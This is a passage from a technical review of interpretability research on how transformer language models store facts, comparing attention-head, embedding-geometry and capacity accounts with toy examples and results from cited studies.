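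The example also shows that the weights may look little like the facts they encode. Astrid's row is empty, so the head answers both questions about her from defaults, which are Singapore for "born_in" and Malaysia for "lives_in". The scores for Bernard and Colin are strong enough to override these defaults. Someone who searched the table for Astrid's birthplace would find nothing, although the model gets it right. Wong chose the numbers by hand, so they show what a head can do but not what training produces. Nichani and colleagues proved more generally that attention matrices alone can store a whole set of synthetic facts.

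### Interference and rank in a head with two facts

In another simple case, a head stores the countries of two landmarks. Let e_Eiffel and e_Colosseum be the subjects' vectors and u_France and u_Italy the answers' rows in the unembedding matrix. All have length 1, and for now all are perpendicular. Set the OV matrix to

W_O W_V = u_France e_Eiffelᵀ + u_Italy e_Colosseumᵀ

On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the head gives 0.8 of its attention to the subject. The other 0.2 goes to tokens whose vectors are perpendicular to both subjects, so they add nothing. The head's output is

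0.8 [u_France (e_Eiffel · e_Eiffel) + u_Italy (e_Colosseum · e_Eiffel)] = 0.8 u_France

France therefore scores 0.8 and Italy 0. On a prompt about the Colosseum, the scores are reversed. If every other token in a vocabulary of 50,000 scores 0, a score of 0.8 gives the right country almost no probability. But a head can have larger weights, and multiplying the matrix by 20 raises the score to 16 and the probability to about 99%.

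If the two subjects' vectors overlap, with a dot product of 0.2, France still scores 0.8 with the original matrix, but Italy scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and France's lead shrinks to 0.64. Stronger attention would not improve the ratio, because it multiplies both scores equally. The errors also add up, so if the head stored five Italian landmarks, each with an overlap of 0.2 with the Eiffel Tower, Italy would score 0.8 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.8 and tie with France.

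Training could avoid this error for a small number of subjects. In the two-landmark example, replacing e_Eiffel in the matrix with (e_Eiffel − 0.2 e_Colosseum)/0.96, and e_Colosseum with the matching expression, removes the interference completely. This works as long as no subject's vector is a linear combination of the others. That condition cannot hold once there are more subjects than dimensions.

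The head's width also limits what it can store. Because W_V compresses its input, the rank of W_O W_V can't exceed the head's dimension, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes. Rank is the number of independent directions in which the head can write. The toy matrix has rank 2, and adding a thousand more French and Italian landmarks wouldn't change that, because they would all use the same two outputs. Facts with many different answers are harder to store because a head with 64 dimensions can't, for example, write 200 countries in 200 perpendicular directions.

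It can still put the right country first, though by a smaller margin. For example, if 200 answer vectors were spaced evenly around a unit circle in two dimensions, each would have a larger dot product with itself than with any other. But neighbouring vectors would be only 1.8 degrees apart, so the right answer would lead by about 0.0005. Several heads can share the work if they use different directions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* found weak evidence that heads read from distinct parts of the residual stream but write to slightly less distinct ones.

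### The three-stage account of recall

In a full-sized model, later heads receive hidden states instead of input embeddings. In 2023, Geva and colleagues traced factual recall in two such models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, to find out what the heads contribute. They used about 1,200 prompts per model from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built for their editing experiments. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which both models complete with "Apple".

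Geva and colleagues' main method, attention knockout, cuts the link between two positions by setting its attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight exactly zero. They cut the link in every head across several consecutive layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked at one layer could otherwise pass at the next. The information may still have passed at an earlier layer, so the method can miss some routes.

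Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the subject's tokens lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, mostly at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject, and this held whether or not the subject came first in the sentence. Part of the drop occurs because blocking attention to the first token of a prompt hurts the prediction whatever that token is. When Geva and colleagues left attention to the first position intact, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%.

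They then examined what the subject's hidden state contains when the end of the prompt attends to it. They collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention each subject, applied the logit lens at the subject's last token, and counted how many of the top 50 tokens were among these words. In the upper layers, the share approached 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share was much lower for the subject's input embeddings, where even the best-scoring token averaged 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

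The additional attributes came mainly from MLPs. Setting ten consecutive early MLP outputs to zero at the subject's last token reduced the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%. These results support the first two stages of the account, in which the subject is enriched and the relation moves to the end of the prompt.

In the third stage, attribute extraction, attention carries the answer to the last position in the prompt. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token of a layer's attention output matched the model's final answer. In GPT-2 XL, attention outputs met this criterion in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, compared with 31.3% for MLP outputs at the same position. In GPT-J, the figures were 76.7% and 41%. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the attention extraction rate in GPT-2 XL from 68.2%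 to 30.2%.

At extraction, the answer's average rank was 999.5 in the subject's hidden state and 1 in the attention output. A head that simply copied the hidden state would pass on the token that ranked first there. Attention therefore also amplifies one attribute over hundreds of tokens that had scored higher.

Geva and colleagues tested whether the weights contain the association by multiplying each head's OV matrix by the embedding matrix on both sides, which produces a token table like the one derived above. They looked up the subject's tokens and checked whether the answer was among the ten highest entries. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head contained the pair in its weights. In GPT-2 XL, 150 of the 1,200 heads contained these pairs, most between layers 24 and 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of prompts, and their tables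 contained hundreds of pairs, including "Korea" with "Seoul" and "Blackhawks" with "Chicago".

Some of these pairs are guesses from names rather than facts about individuals. One head links "van" with "Amsterdam", which gives the right city for Philippus van Limborch but would also favour Amsterdam for many other people with Dutch names. Another links "Sven" with "Swedish". The lookup is also approximate, because it feeds the head an input embedding instead of the enriched hidden state it receives in a real run. For most extractions, no head's table contained the pair.

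### Reading a head's function from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned this lookup into a general method called MAPS. For a relation such as country to capital, they collect pairs of single tokens, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). They then calculate the share of pairs for which the second token is among the first token's top entries in a head's table, usually the top 10, or the top 25 for Llama-3.1, which has a larger vocabulary. If the share is at least 15%, they say that the head implements the relation. The method needs no prompts, so a poor choice of text can't cause it to miss a function.

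They scored every head in six models on 20 relations and compared the scores with what the heads did on real prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for country to capital, but only 0.46 for a company's products and 0.44 for the location of a work, two relations with more specific facts. The method builds its table from single tokens, but the estimates mostly held for subjects of several tokens.

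Elhelo and Geva also removed heads, starting with those that scored highest for a relation. Removing up to 150 of Pythia 12B's 1,440 heads lowered its accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%. Removing random heads left accuracy at 95%, and removing the heads that scored highest for capitals barely changed performance on the comparison relations. For a country's language, accuracy fell from 100% to 8%. The drops were often smaller in Llama-3.1, but in 9 of 11 relations they exceeded the drops in both comparisons. The experiment shows that the heads' weights predict which facts depend on them, though the heads might only select capitals that earlier layers have already retrieved.

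A head can also make the correct answer more likely without storing the fact. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts that contradict what it has learned, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Two heads in the last two layers accounted for most of attention's contribution in favour of the true answer, "Apple". These heads attended to "Google" and lowered its score, which requires no information about who developed the iPhone. Researchers can identify such heads from their weights, because the heads' tables contain large negative entries. Elhelo and Geva found that 20% to 36% of the heads they classified suppressed at least one kind of answer.

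Later studies mostly split the OV matrix into simpler parts. The standard tool is the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum

W_O W_V = Σ_k σ_k p_k q_kᵀ

in which each term detects one direction q_k in the input and writes one direction p_k, with strength σ_k. The q_k are perpendicular to one another, and so are the p_k. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) uses this tool to list the tokens that the heads from Ortu and colleagues' experiment encode most strongly. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, found that a single head can perform several functions along different directions. Their tasks involved names, pronouns and number comparisons, so the result is only indirect evidence about facts. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same decomposition to CLIP, a model that links images with text, and likewise needs no input data.

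The parts needn't correspond to individual facts, however. The toy matrix for the two landmarks is the sum of a France–Eiffel term and an Italy–Colosseum term, but it also equals

½ (u_France + u_Italy)(e_Eiffel + e_Colosseum)ᵀ + ½ (u_France − u_Italy)(e_Eiffel − e_Colosseum)ᵀ

Both are valid singular value decompositions. The second has a term for "European landmark" and another for the difference between the two, and neither term contains a fact.

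Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, studied which words align with these input directions in ten models, including several released in 2025 and 2026. Words with specific meanings, such as "Newton", aligned more strongly than words such as "he", so heads write more information from them to other positions. The OV weights are adapted to the kind of word that serves as the subject of a fact. This fits the attention view, but the same adaptation would also be useful in a head that only moves information.

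### Do heads store facts or only read them out?

The main objection to the attention view is that heads deliver facts that MLPs have already retrieved. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) states that attention routes information between positions, while MLP weights directly encode the associations. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, describe a similar view as canonical. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) finds the same division in transformers that memorise sequences, where heads identify the current sequence for the MLP, which supplies the stored memory.

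Much of the evidence from the three-stage account supports the objection. Removing early MLPs erased most of the subject's attributes long before the extracting heads acted. Ortu and colleagues also found that the first MLP in GPT-2 small raised the true answer's logit at the subject, from 9.7 to 13.5 on average at its second appearance. In Nanda and colleagues' work on athletes, a fixed readout built from one head's OV circuit worked well only after several MLP layers had processed the name.

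The reply is that the model also has to learn to read facts out. An MLP may represent "in France" with a direction that bears little similarity to the unembedding direction for the token "France". Some later component must convert one into the other, and the answer's average rank of about 1,000 before extraction suggests that the heads do much of this conversion. Chughtai and colleagues studied such conversions in Pythia 2.8B by using each head's OV circuit and the unembedding as a probe on enriched subjects. One head picked out basketball but no other sport, and the probes for sports found none for Stephen Hawking.

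How much of a fact this learned conversion contains depends on what the head responds to. Write f_c for the direction that means "in country c". A head that converts these directions into country names has the matrix

W_O W_V = Σ_c u_c f_cᵀ

with about 200 terms, one per country. It works for every landmark in the world, including any that the MLPs learn about later, yet no term mentions the Eiffel Tower. Changing the France term would change the answer for every French landmark at once. The head has learned how to express countries, while the link between this tower and France lies elsewhere. In the earlier toy matrix, each landmark had its own term, and removing one would have removed only that fact.

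For some facts the distinction disappears. For the capital of France, the subject is itself a country, so a head that converts the direction for France into "Paris" contains the whole fact. The attention view is therefore most plausible for relations between common words, such as countries and their capitals or languages, and less plausible for thousands of athletes or buildings with names of several tokens. Elhelo and Geva's correlations fit this pattern, although a low correlation only means that the weights predict a head's behaviour poorly, which could have other causes.

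In principle, one can measure where a head gets its answer. The OV circuit is linear, so apart from normalisation its output splits into contributions from the subject's input embedding e, the earlier MLP outputs m_l and the earlier attention outputs a_l:

W_O W_V x = W_O W_V e + Σ_l W_O W_V m_l + Σ_l W_O W_V a_l

If heads only read out what MLPs wrote, most of the answer's score should come from the middle term. In a related test, Geva and colleagues gave the attention layers the subject's hidden states from much earlier layers, including the input embeddings. This reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%, so enrichment matters a great deal, but some extraction still occurred without it.

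The balance between attention and MLPs may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs matter most for recalling facts in GPT-based models, while facts are more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models.

Even when a head produces an answer directly from the input embedding, the fact may be stored in either the head or the embedding. The head's matrix may map "France" to "Paris" even though the two embeddings are unrelated. Or training may have put information about Paris in the embedding of "France", so that the head only has to select it.

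## The view that facts are directions in the embeddings

The idea that an arrangement of vectors can hold facts is older than the transformer. Word2Vec, a method from 2013, learns one vector per word from the words that appear near it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes its best-known result, which is that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector closest to the one for "queen". Some facts follow the same pattern. Paris minus France plus Spain is close to Madrid, so the vector from a country to its capital must be roughly the same in both cases. Word2Vec has no attention or MLP layers, so any fact it captures must be in its vectors. In a transformer, the same pattern could come from the embeddings, the layers that process them, or both.

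### Linear relation decoding

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern inside transformers. Let s be the hidden state at the subject's last token after some intermediate layer, and let o be the final hidden state at the end of the prompt, from which the model predicts the answer. Many layers of attention and MLPs lie between the two, so o is a complicated function F(s, c) of s and the rest of the prompt, c. The researchers tested whether a much simpler function gives nearly the same result:

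o ≈ β W s + b

Here W is a matrix, b is a vector and β is a constant. The same W and b must work for every subject of a relation. The word-analogy rule is the special case in which W is the identity matrix and the relation only adds b.

Hernandez and colleagues calculated W from the model instead of training it. When s changes slightly, the change in o is approximately that change multiplied by the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives ∂F/∂s. They computed the Jacobian for eight example subjects, then set W to the average Jacobian and b to the average of F(s, c) − (∂F/∂s) s. The Jacobian underestimated how much o changes between subjects, so they multiplied W by a factor β, which was 2.25 for GPT-J.

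They used two measures of success. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model predict the same first token of the answer. Causality measures whether changing s in the direction that W implies changes the model's answer. For example, GPT-J knows that Miles Davis played the trumpet and that Cat Stevens played the guitar. With o and o′ as the final hidden states for the two musicians, the researchers calculated

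Δs = W† (o′ − o)

where W† is an approximate inverse of W. They added Δs to the hidden state for Miles Davis, and GPT-J then continued the sentence with "guitar".

The test covered 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, and counted only facts that the model recalled correctly. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with GPT-J on most subjects. Results for individual relations varied widely:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
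|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete to sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Landmark to country | 91 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| Company to headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Person to mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| Company to chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

The relation between the Eiffel Tower and France is in the third row, where the map matched the model for only about a third of landmarks. The map did worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. GPT-J named dozens of chief executives correctly, so it must retrieve them in a way that a linear map doesn't capture. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode such relations linearly at a single layer because they have too many possible answers.

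A faithful map doesn't show where the fact is stored. When the researchers applied their method to the subject's input embedding, faithfulness was low, which they attribute to early layers not yet having enriched the embedding. Later layers may also contribute, because W comes from the model's own weights. If a late attention head turns the direction for France into the direction for Paris, the Jacobian includes that association. A good fit therefore shows that the computation after s is nearly linear, but not whether s already contains the answer.

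The maps are also less specific than the relations they come from. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several maps worked on relations they weren't built for, sometimes with a faithfulness above 0.7. For instance, the maps for a capital city's country and a dish's country both extract a general "country of X". Because of this overlap, a compact model with fewer than a million parameters could replace 47 separate matrices totalling 788 million parameters. On a larger set of relations, however, the compact model's accuracy averaged only 0.42 for subjects outside its training data, compared with 0.30 for always guessing the most common answer.

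This overlap suggests that hidden states for very different subjects represent "France" in a similar way. It also means that a linear map may extract a country without identifying the relation. If a person's hidden state contains both a country of birth and a country of residence, a map that extracts any country would mix them up.

Whether a relation becomes linear depends partly on the training data. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 25 factual relations in GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model with public training data. They counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text. The average count for a relation correlated with causality at 0.82, more strongly than the count for the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Causality averaged above 0.9 once the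 pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held both early and late in training. The study did not alter the training data, so frequency may not be what makes a relation linear. If it is, results for capitals may not apply to the many facts that appear only a few times in the training text.

### Recall by adding a vector

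Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) found a process closer to the original word analogies in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*. They asked GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland after one solved example about France. At the end of the prompt, the logit lens ranked "Poland" first for several layers, until the output of layer 19's MLP switched the top prediction to "Warsaw".

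The researchers saved this output vector, o_city, and tested it on meaningless text that repeated the words "table mug free China". This text leads the model to predict "China" and contains nothing about capitals. When they replaced the outputs of the last six MLPs with o_city, "Beijing" became the model's top prediction.

Since o_city came from a question about Poland, it is unlikely to contain the capital of China. Leaving out normalisation, the logit of a token v after the addition is

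u_v · x + u_v · o_city

where x is the hidden state and u_v is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The second term is the same whichever country the prompt mentions. It can raise the scores of all capitals, but it can't favour Beijing for China and Warsaw for Poland. With invented numbers, suppose the hidden state for China gives "China" a score of 10, "Beijing" 6 and "Warsaw" 4. If o_city adds 5 to every capital and subtracts 3 from every country, the scores become 7, 11 and 9, and "Beijing" wins because it already led "Warsaw". On this account, the arrangement of the vectors pairs each country with its capital, and the MLP only selects the kind of answer. Attention kept running during the experiment, however, so heads in the last layers may have supplied some of the pairing.

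The method worked only some of the time. On a list of 248 countries and territories, the capital's typical rank improved from about tenth to third. It came first in 21.3% of cases, but the vector had no real effect in about 37%. A similar vector for capitalising words put the right token first 53.5% of the time, and one for the past tense of verbs did so 7.8% of the time. In GPT-J, the effect on capital cities was much weaker.

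Merullo and colleagues found signs of this process only in one-to-one relations, such as country to capital. They found none for a country's official language or a person's nationality, and word vectors have the same weakness. This is probably because adding a fixed vector shifts all subjects equally, so two French landmarks remain as far apart as before, although both should end at "France". Multiplying by a matrix W can remove the differences between them, which may be why linear decoding works for some relations where addition fails. Many landmarks share a country, so vector addition probably doesn't explain how a model recalls the Eiffel Tower's country.

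### Associative and geometric memory

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, state the difference between the two kinds of storage as a pair of formulas. They treat a set of facts as a graph, in which each entity is a node and an edge joins two entities that appear together in training. Let Φ(u) be the embedding of entity u, and let f(u)[v] be the logit the model gives to v when its input is u. In an associative memory,

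f(u)[v] = Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), with W = Σ Φ(a) Φ(b)ᵀ over all edges (a, b)

The embeddings are random or perpendicular, and only W contains the edges. In a geometric memory,

f(u)[v] = Φ_geom(u) · Φ_geom(v)

There is no W, so the positions of the embeddings have to encode which entities belong together.

Suppose a model learns from examples that pair the Eiffel Tower with Paris and Paris with France, but never the tower with France. An associative memory with perpendicular embeddings of length 1 gives each known pair a score of 1 and the tower and France a score of 0. A geometric memory could use the vectors (1, 0) for the tower, (0.8, 0.6) for Paris and (0.28, 0.96) for France. Each known pair then scores 0.8, and the tower and France score 0.28. An unrelated entity could have a vector perpendicular to all three and score 0 with each of them. The geometric memory has linked the tower to France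 without an example of that pair. It can also create false links, because it makes entities similar whenever they have neighbours in common.

Graph theory explains why embeddings can capture distant links. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for each pair of connected entities and a 0 elsewhere. Each entry of A^ℓ counts the routes of ℓ steps between two entities. Raising A to a power increases the weight of the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues relative to the rest, so these eigenvectors describe the large-scale structure of the graph. Embeddings built mainly from them reflect connections over many steps, even though A itself lists only direct ones.

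### The path-star task

Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained transformers on path-star graphs to find out which kind of memory the models form. Such a graph has one central node, the root, from which separate paths of equal length lead outwards. The model learned the edges from pairs of neighbouring nodes. It also learned to output a whole path, starting from the root, when given the path's last node.

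The first step is the hardest, because the model has to choose the one branch at the root that leads to the given end. After that, each node has only one successor. With an associative memory, the model would have to trace the path backwards, looking up one predecessor after another without writing any of them down. Learning to chain ten lookups from the final result alone should be extremely slow, because a chain with nine correct steps is rewarded no more than one with none. Noroozizadeh and colleagues expect training time to grow exponentially with path length, although they have no proof for this exact task.

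The models learned it anyway, on graphs with up to 50,000 nodes and paths six to ten steps long. The researchers trained them only on the edges and the first step of 75% of the paths, and the models predicted the first step of the remaining paths with up to 100% accuracy. Mamba, a sequence model without attention, also succeeded. Models with frozen embeddings failed to learn the chain of lookups, as the researchers had expected of an associative memory.

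The model succeeded because, in its embeddings, the end of a path was closer to the first node of that path than to the first nodes of other paths. The model can therefore find the right branch by comparing the end node with the root's neighbours, which takes one step instead of ten.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues examined four possible reasons why a geometric memory forms and rejected each of them. The model doesn't have to learn to find paths, because the same structure appeared in models that had learned only the edges. The small models also had enough room for an associative memory, since they could still memorise every edge with their embeddings frozen at random values. The geometry also appeared without weight decay or dropout, two common methods that discourage memorisation.

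Faster learning does not explain the geometric solution on a tiny path-star graph, where associative storage formed in 2 training steps and geometric storage took about 100. The researchers also calculate that, for sparse graphs such as these, an associative memory is at most twice as complex as a geometric one, and sometimes no more complex. This weakens the remaining explanation, that training gradually compresses what the model has learned into a more compact geometric form.

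They have a partial answer for a simpler network, with one table of embeddings and nothing else between input and output. Its embeddings settled on the graph's main eigenvectors even when they had more dimensions than the graph had nodes. Transformers formed a less orderly version of the same arrangement. The researchers suspect this is a mixture of geometric and associative memory, but they can't yet measure the proportions.

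The edges in path-star graphs have no labels, whereas ordinary facts involve different relations, such as the one connecting the Eiffel Tower to France and the one connecting it to iron. Noroozizadeh and colleagues consider the associative account sufficient for independent facts and think the geometric account is needed only when facts are interconnected. They leave open whether their results extend to natural language.

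### Subject embeddings that contain the answers

Ravfogel and colleagues added relations to the geometric account. They considered N subjects and R relations. Each relation randomly assigns every subject a different answer from a pool of N answers that all the relations share. Because the facts are random, a model can't work out one from another and has to memorise them all.

The researchers first designed a one-layer transformer that stores these facts in its embeddings. Each answer a has a code v_a, a list of 6 log₂ N numbers, each +1 or −1. A subject's embedding consists of the codes for its R answers, one after another. The Eiffel Tower's embedding might contain the code for France, followed by the codes for Paris and iron. A relation's embedding is all zeros except in one extra position, which contains the relation's number j.

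Attention adds the embeddings of the subject and the relation. The MLP then has to keep the block for relation j and delete the others. For each number v in block k, it computes

ReLU(v − p) − ReLU(−v − p), with p = 2 |j − k|

In the right block, k equals j, so p is 0 and the result is v. In every other block, p is at least 2. Since v is always +1 or −1, both terms are zero there, and so is the result. The MLP then adds the blocks together, which leaves the code of the correct answer.

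None of the MLP's weights are specific to a particular subject. It acts as a selector, and the same weights would work for any set of facts. Ravfogel and colleagues also designed a version without an MLP, in which R attention heads each copy one block and the relation determines which head is active. So either an MLP or attention heads can do the selecting, as long as the embeddings contain the answers.

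The design needs 6R log₂ N + 1 dimensions, or 1,153 for N = 4,096 subjects and R = 16 relations. Doubling the number of subjects adds only 96 dimensions. But the embedding table also needs a new row for every subject, so the total number of parameters is similar to that of a design that keeps the facts in its weights.

### Do trained models find this solution?

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on such random facts, with 4,096 subjects and between 2 and 16 relations. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for perfect recall in every case, far fewer than the design requires. As a control, they froze the subject and answer embeddings at random values, which forced the model to store the facts elsewhere. The model could still learn all the facts, but it needed at least 512 dimensions for 16 relations.

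They also varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, with 8 relations. With learned embeddings, the number of dimensions required grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects, as the theory predicts. With frozen embeddings, the number required grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects when the MLP had a fixed width, and roughly with the square root of the number of subjects when the MLP could grow too.

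For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from the learned subject embeddings to answers and tested it on other subjects. With enough dimensions, these maps were almost always right, so a subject's embedding is close to a sum of vectors for its answers, as expected. With frozen embeddings, the maps did no better than chance. When the researchers changed the part of a subject's embedding that encoded one answer, the model usually gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept its answers for other relations.

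The linear maps also enabled the frozen-MLP test described earlier, in which an old MLP produced many of the right answers for new random facts. The researchers used the maps in reverse to calculate subject embeddings that would encode the new answers. The same procedure gave results near chance in models trained with frozen embeddings, so the transfer depends on how the model learned its facts.

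The mistakes of models with too few dimensions are further evidence. If a subject's answers overlap in its embedding, the MLP should have trouble separating them and should sometimes return the answer to a different question about the same subject. The researchers counted such errors in models with 4,096 subjects and 16 relations:

| Embeddings | Dimensions | Accuracy | Share of errors with the right subject but the wrong relation |
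|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 24 | 6% | 78% |
| Learned | 32 | 13% | 81% |
| Learned | 48 | 59% | 84% |
| Frozen | 128 | 7% | 10% |
| Frozen | 256 | 55% | 39% |

Random guessing would produce this error about 0.4% of the time. In the 48-dimensional model, the right answer had 36% of the probability on average, and the subject's other answers together had 34%. Models with frozen embeddings made this error far less often at similar accuracy.

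The closest equivalent to these errors in language would be answering "Paris" when asked for the Eiffel Tower's country. Ravfogel and colleagues compare them to a language model that confuses one capital city with another. That comparison is weak because giving Madrid as the capital of France gets the relation right but the subject wrong, and only 2.7% of the 48-dimensional model's errors were answers that belonged to a similar subject.

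### Questions with several steps

Storing facts in the input embedding table makes it harder to answer questions such as "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" The embedding of x can encode who his wife is, but the fact about her mother is stored in the wife's own row. The model can only look up that row if the wife's name appears as a token.

Ravfogel and colleagues proved that a model that answers in one pass must therefore be larger in some other way. In one design, each embedding contains the answer to every possible chain of questions, so its size grows as R^k log N for chains of k steps. With 16 relations and four steps, there are 65,536 chains per subject. In another design, the MLPs store the single facts and each layer looks up one step of the chain, so the MLP width grows as N times R.

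If the model writes down each intermediate answer, it can look up that answer's row and continue from there. Its embeddings then need only about R log N + k dimensions. In experiments with 2,048 subjects and 256 dimensions, models with learned embeddings that wrote out their steps were almost perfect even with four steps and 16 relations. Models that answered directly did much worse as the number of steps and relations increased.

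This is compatible with the path-star results, where models jumped over as many as ten steps without writing them out, because a path-star graph is highly regular. All the nodes on a path can share one direction, which is enough for the model to find the right branch. Random facts have no such regularity, so neither one-pass design uses a shortcut. One stores every destination in advance, and the other looks up each step in turn.

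### Pretrained models and names of several tokens

The evidence from full-sized language models is less direct. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, using facts about people, companies, films, buildings and programming languages. They trained each probe to map the hidden state at the subject's last token to the answer's unembedding row, then tested it on subjects not used in training.

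The probes were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right answer ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks second, and so on. For people, the average was 0.44 at layer 0, which is the input embedding, and 0.69 at the best layer. For buildings in Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose from 0.31 to 0.55. The best layer was usually 50% to 80% of the way through the model. A separate test on facts from Wikipedia and Wikidata showed a similar pattern. At the best layer, the probes ranked the right answer first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer.

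Even the result at layer 0 may overstate how much the input table stores about individuals. The relations for people included gender, religion, main language and country of birth, which can often be guessed from a name. A probe that associates Italian surnames with Italy will give the right country of birth for many people, even if the table stores nothing about them as individuals.

The embedding table is also limited in what it can store about subjects whose names span several tokens. All names that end in the token "Tower" have the same embedding at that token, so a layer-0 probe that reads it must predict the same country for the Eiffel Tower and Tokyo Tower.

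Adding up the embeddings of all the tokens in a name solves only part of the problem. Suppose a linear readout gives each name a score for basketball, and that the score is the sum of a contribution from the first name and one from the surname. Then

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. If the two real players score above the threshold for "plays basketball", at least one of the other two names must do so as well. Only a nonlinear step that combines the tokens can separate them, and the input table contains no such step. In the Google DeepMind study of athletes, the early MLPs did this work.

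The embedding table could still store facts about subjects with distinctive names. "Eiffel" nearly always refers to the tower or its engineer, so training could put information about France in the embeddings of the word's tokens. Hernandez and colleagues found that the gender associated with a first name was best read from the input embedding. First names are often single tokens, and their gender does not depend on the words around them.

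Small experiments suggest that tokenisation strongly affects how well probes can find facts. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on about 184,000 sentences of real facts, with one token per word. Linear probes found the right answer 71% of the time in the input embeddings and 52% of the time after the layer. This reverses the pattern in large models, perhaps because a one-layer model has no earlier layers in which to assemble a representation of the subject. In a similar experiment where each entity was a single token, however long its name, the probes were right more than 97% of the time.

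### What the view claims about hidden states

The frozen-MLP experiment strongly supports the view that facts are directions in the input embedding table, but only for small models trained on random facts with one token per subject. For pretrained models, the evidence about the input embeddings comes from probes, which show that information is present but not that the model uses it.

If "embedding" means a hidden state in a later layer, the evidence from pretrained models is better. When Hernandez and colleagues changed hidden states in GPT-J along the directions given by W, the model's answer changed as intended in 81% of cases, averaged over all relations. This suggests that the model uses something close to these directions. But this version of the claim describes how a fact is represented while the model runs, without identifying the earlier weights that put it there.

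This version is compatible with the MLP view and partly with the attention view. Early MLPs could work as an associative memory that turns a name into a sum of attributes, and later heads could select from that sum. Noroozizadeh and colleagues would still call the result geometric memory, because their definition allows the geometry to lie in any layer. They acknowledge that it is unclear how to separate associative from geometric memory in a network with many layers.

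## How many facts each part of the network can hold

If part of a transformer is too small to hold the facts the model recalls, they can't all be stored there. To study capacity, some researchers design weights by hand and prove how many facts those weights can store. Others train models on invented facts, whose information content they can calculate, and measure how much the models learn.

### How many pairs fit in one matrix

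The associative memory described earlier, W = Σ_s u_s e_sᵀ, has d² entries. If the subject vectors are exactly perpendicular, it can store only d pairs, because a d-dimensional space can contain at most d mutually perpendicular vectors. Nichani and colleagues proved that with random vectors, the matrix can store about d² pairs, up to logarithmic factors, or roughly one for each entry.

To see why, suppose the matrix holds N pairs and every subject has a different answer. When the input is the vector for subject x, the right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer y scores

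Σ_s (u_y · u_s)(e_s · e_x)

Two random vectors overlap by about 1/√d, so a typical term, the product of two such overlaps, is about 1/d. The terms have random signs and partly cancel, so N of them add up to about √N/d, which is less than 1 as long as N is less than d².

For example, with d = 128 and N = 1,000, a typical wrong answer scores roughly 0.25. The highest of the 999 wrong scores is about three times as large, which is close to the right answer's score. The logarithmic factors in the theorem allow for such high wrong scores.

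The theorem requires every subject to have its own answer. If C landmarks are all in Italy, C of the terms in Italy's score contain u_y · u_y = 1. Each of these terms is about 1/√d, and together they reach about √(C/d). Once C exceeds d, this error is larger than the right answer's score. Nichani and colleagues note that capacity can fall to about d pairs when subjects share answers.

A matrix of limited rank, such as a head's OV matrix, can store about rank times d pairs. A head with 64 dimensions in a model with d = 4,096 could therefore store on the order of 260,000 pairs, ignoring logarithmic factors.

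An MLP can store more pairs than a single matrix because it can be made wider without changing d. In Nichani and colleagues' design, the neurons have random input vectors, and a formula sets their output vectors so that the MLP's output is approximately

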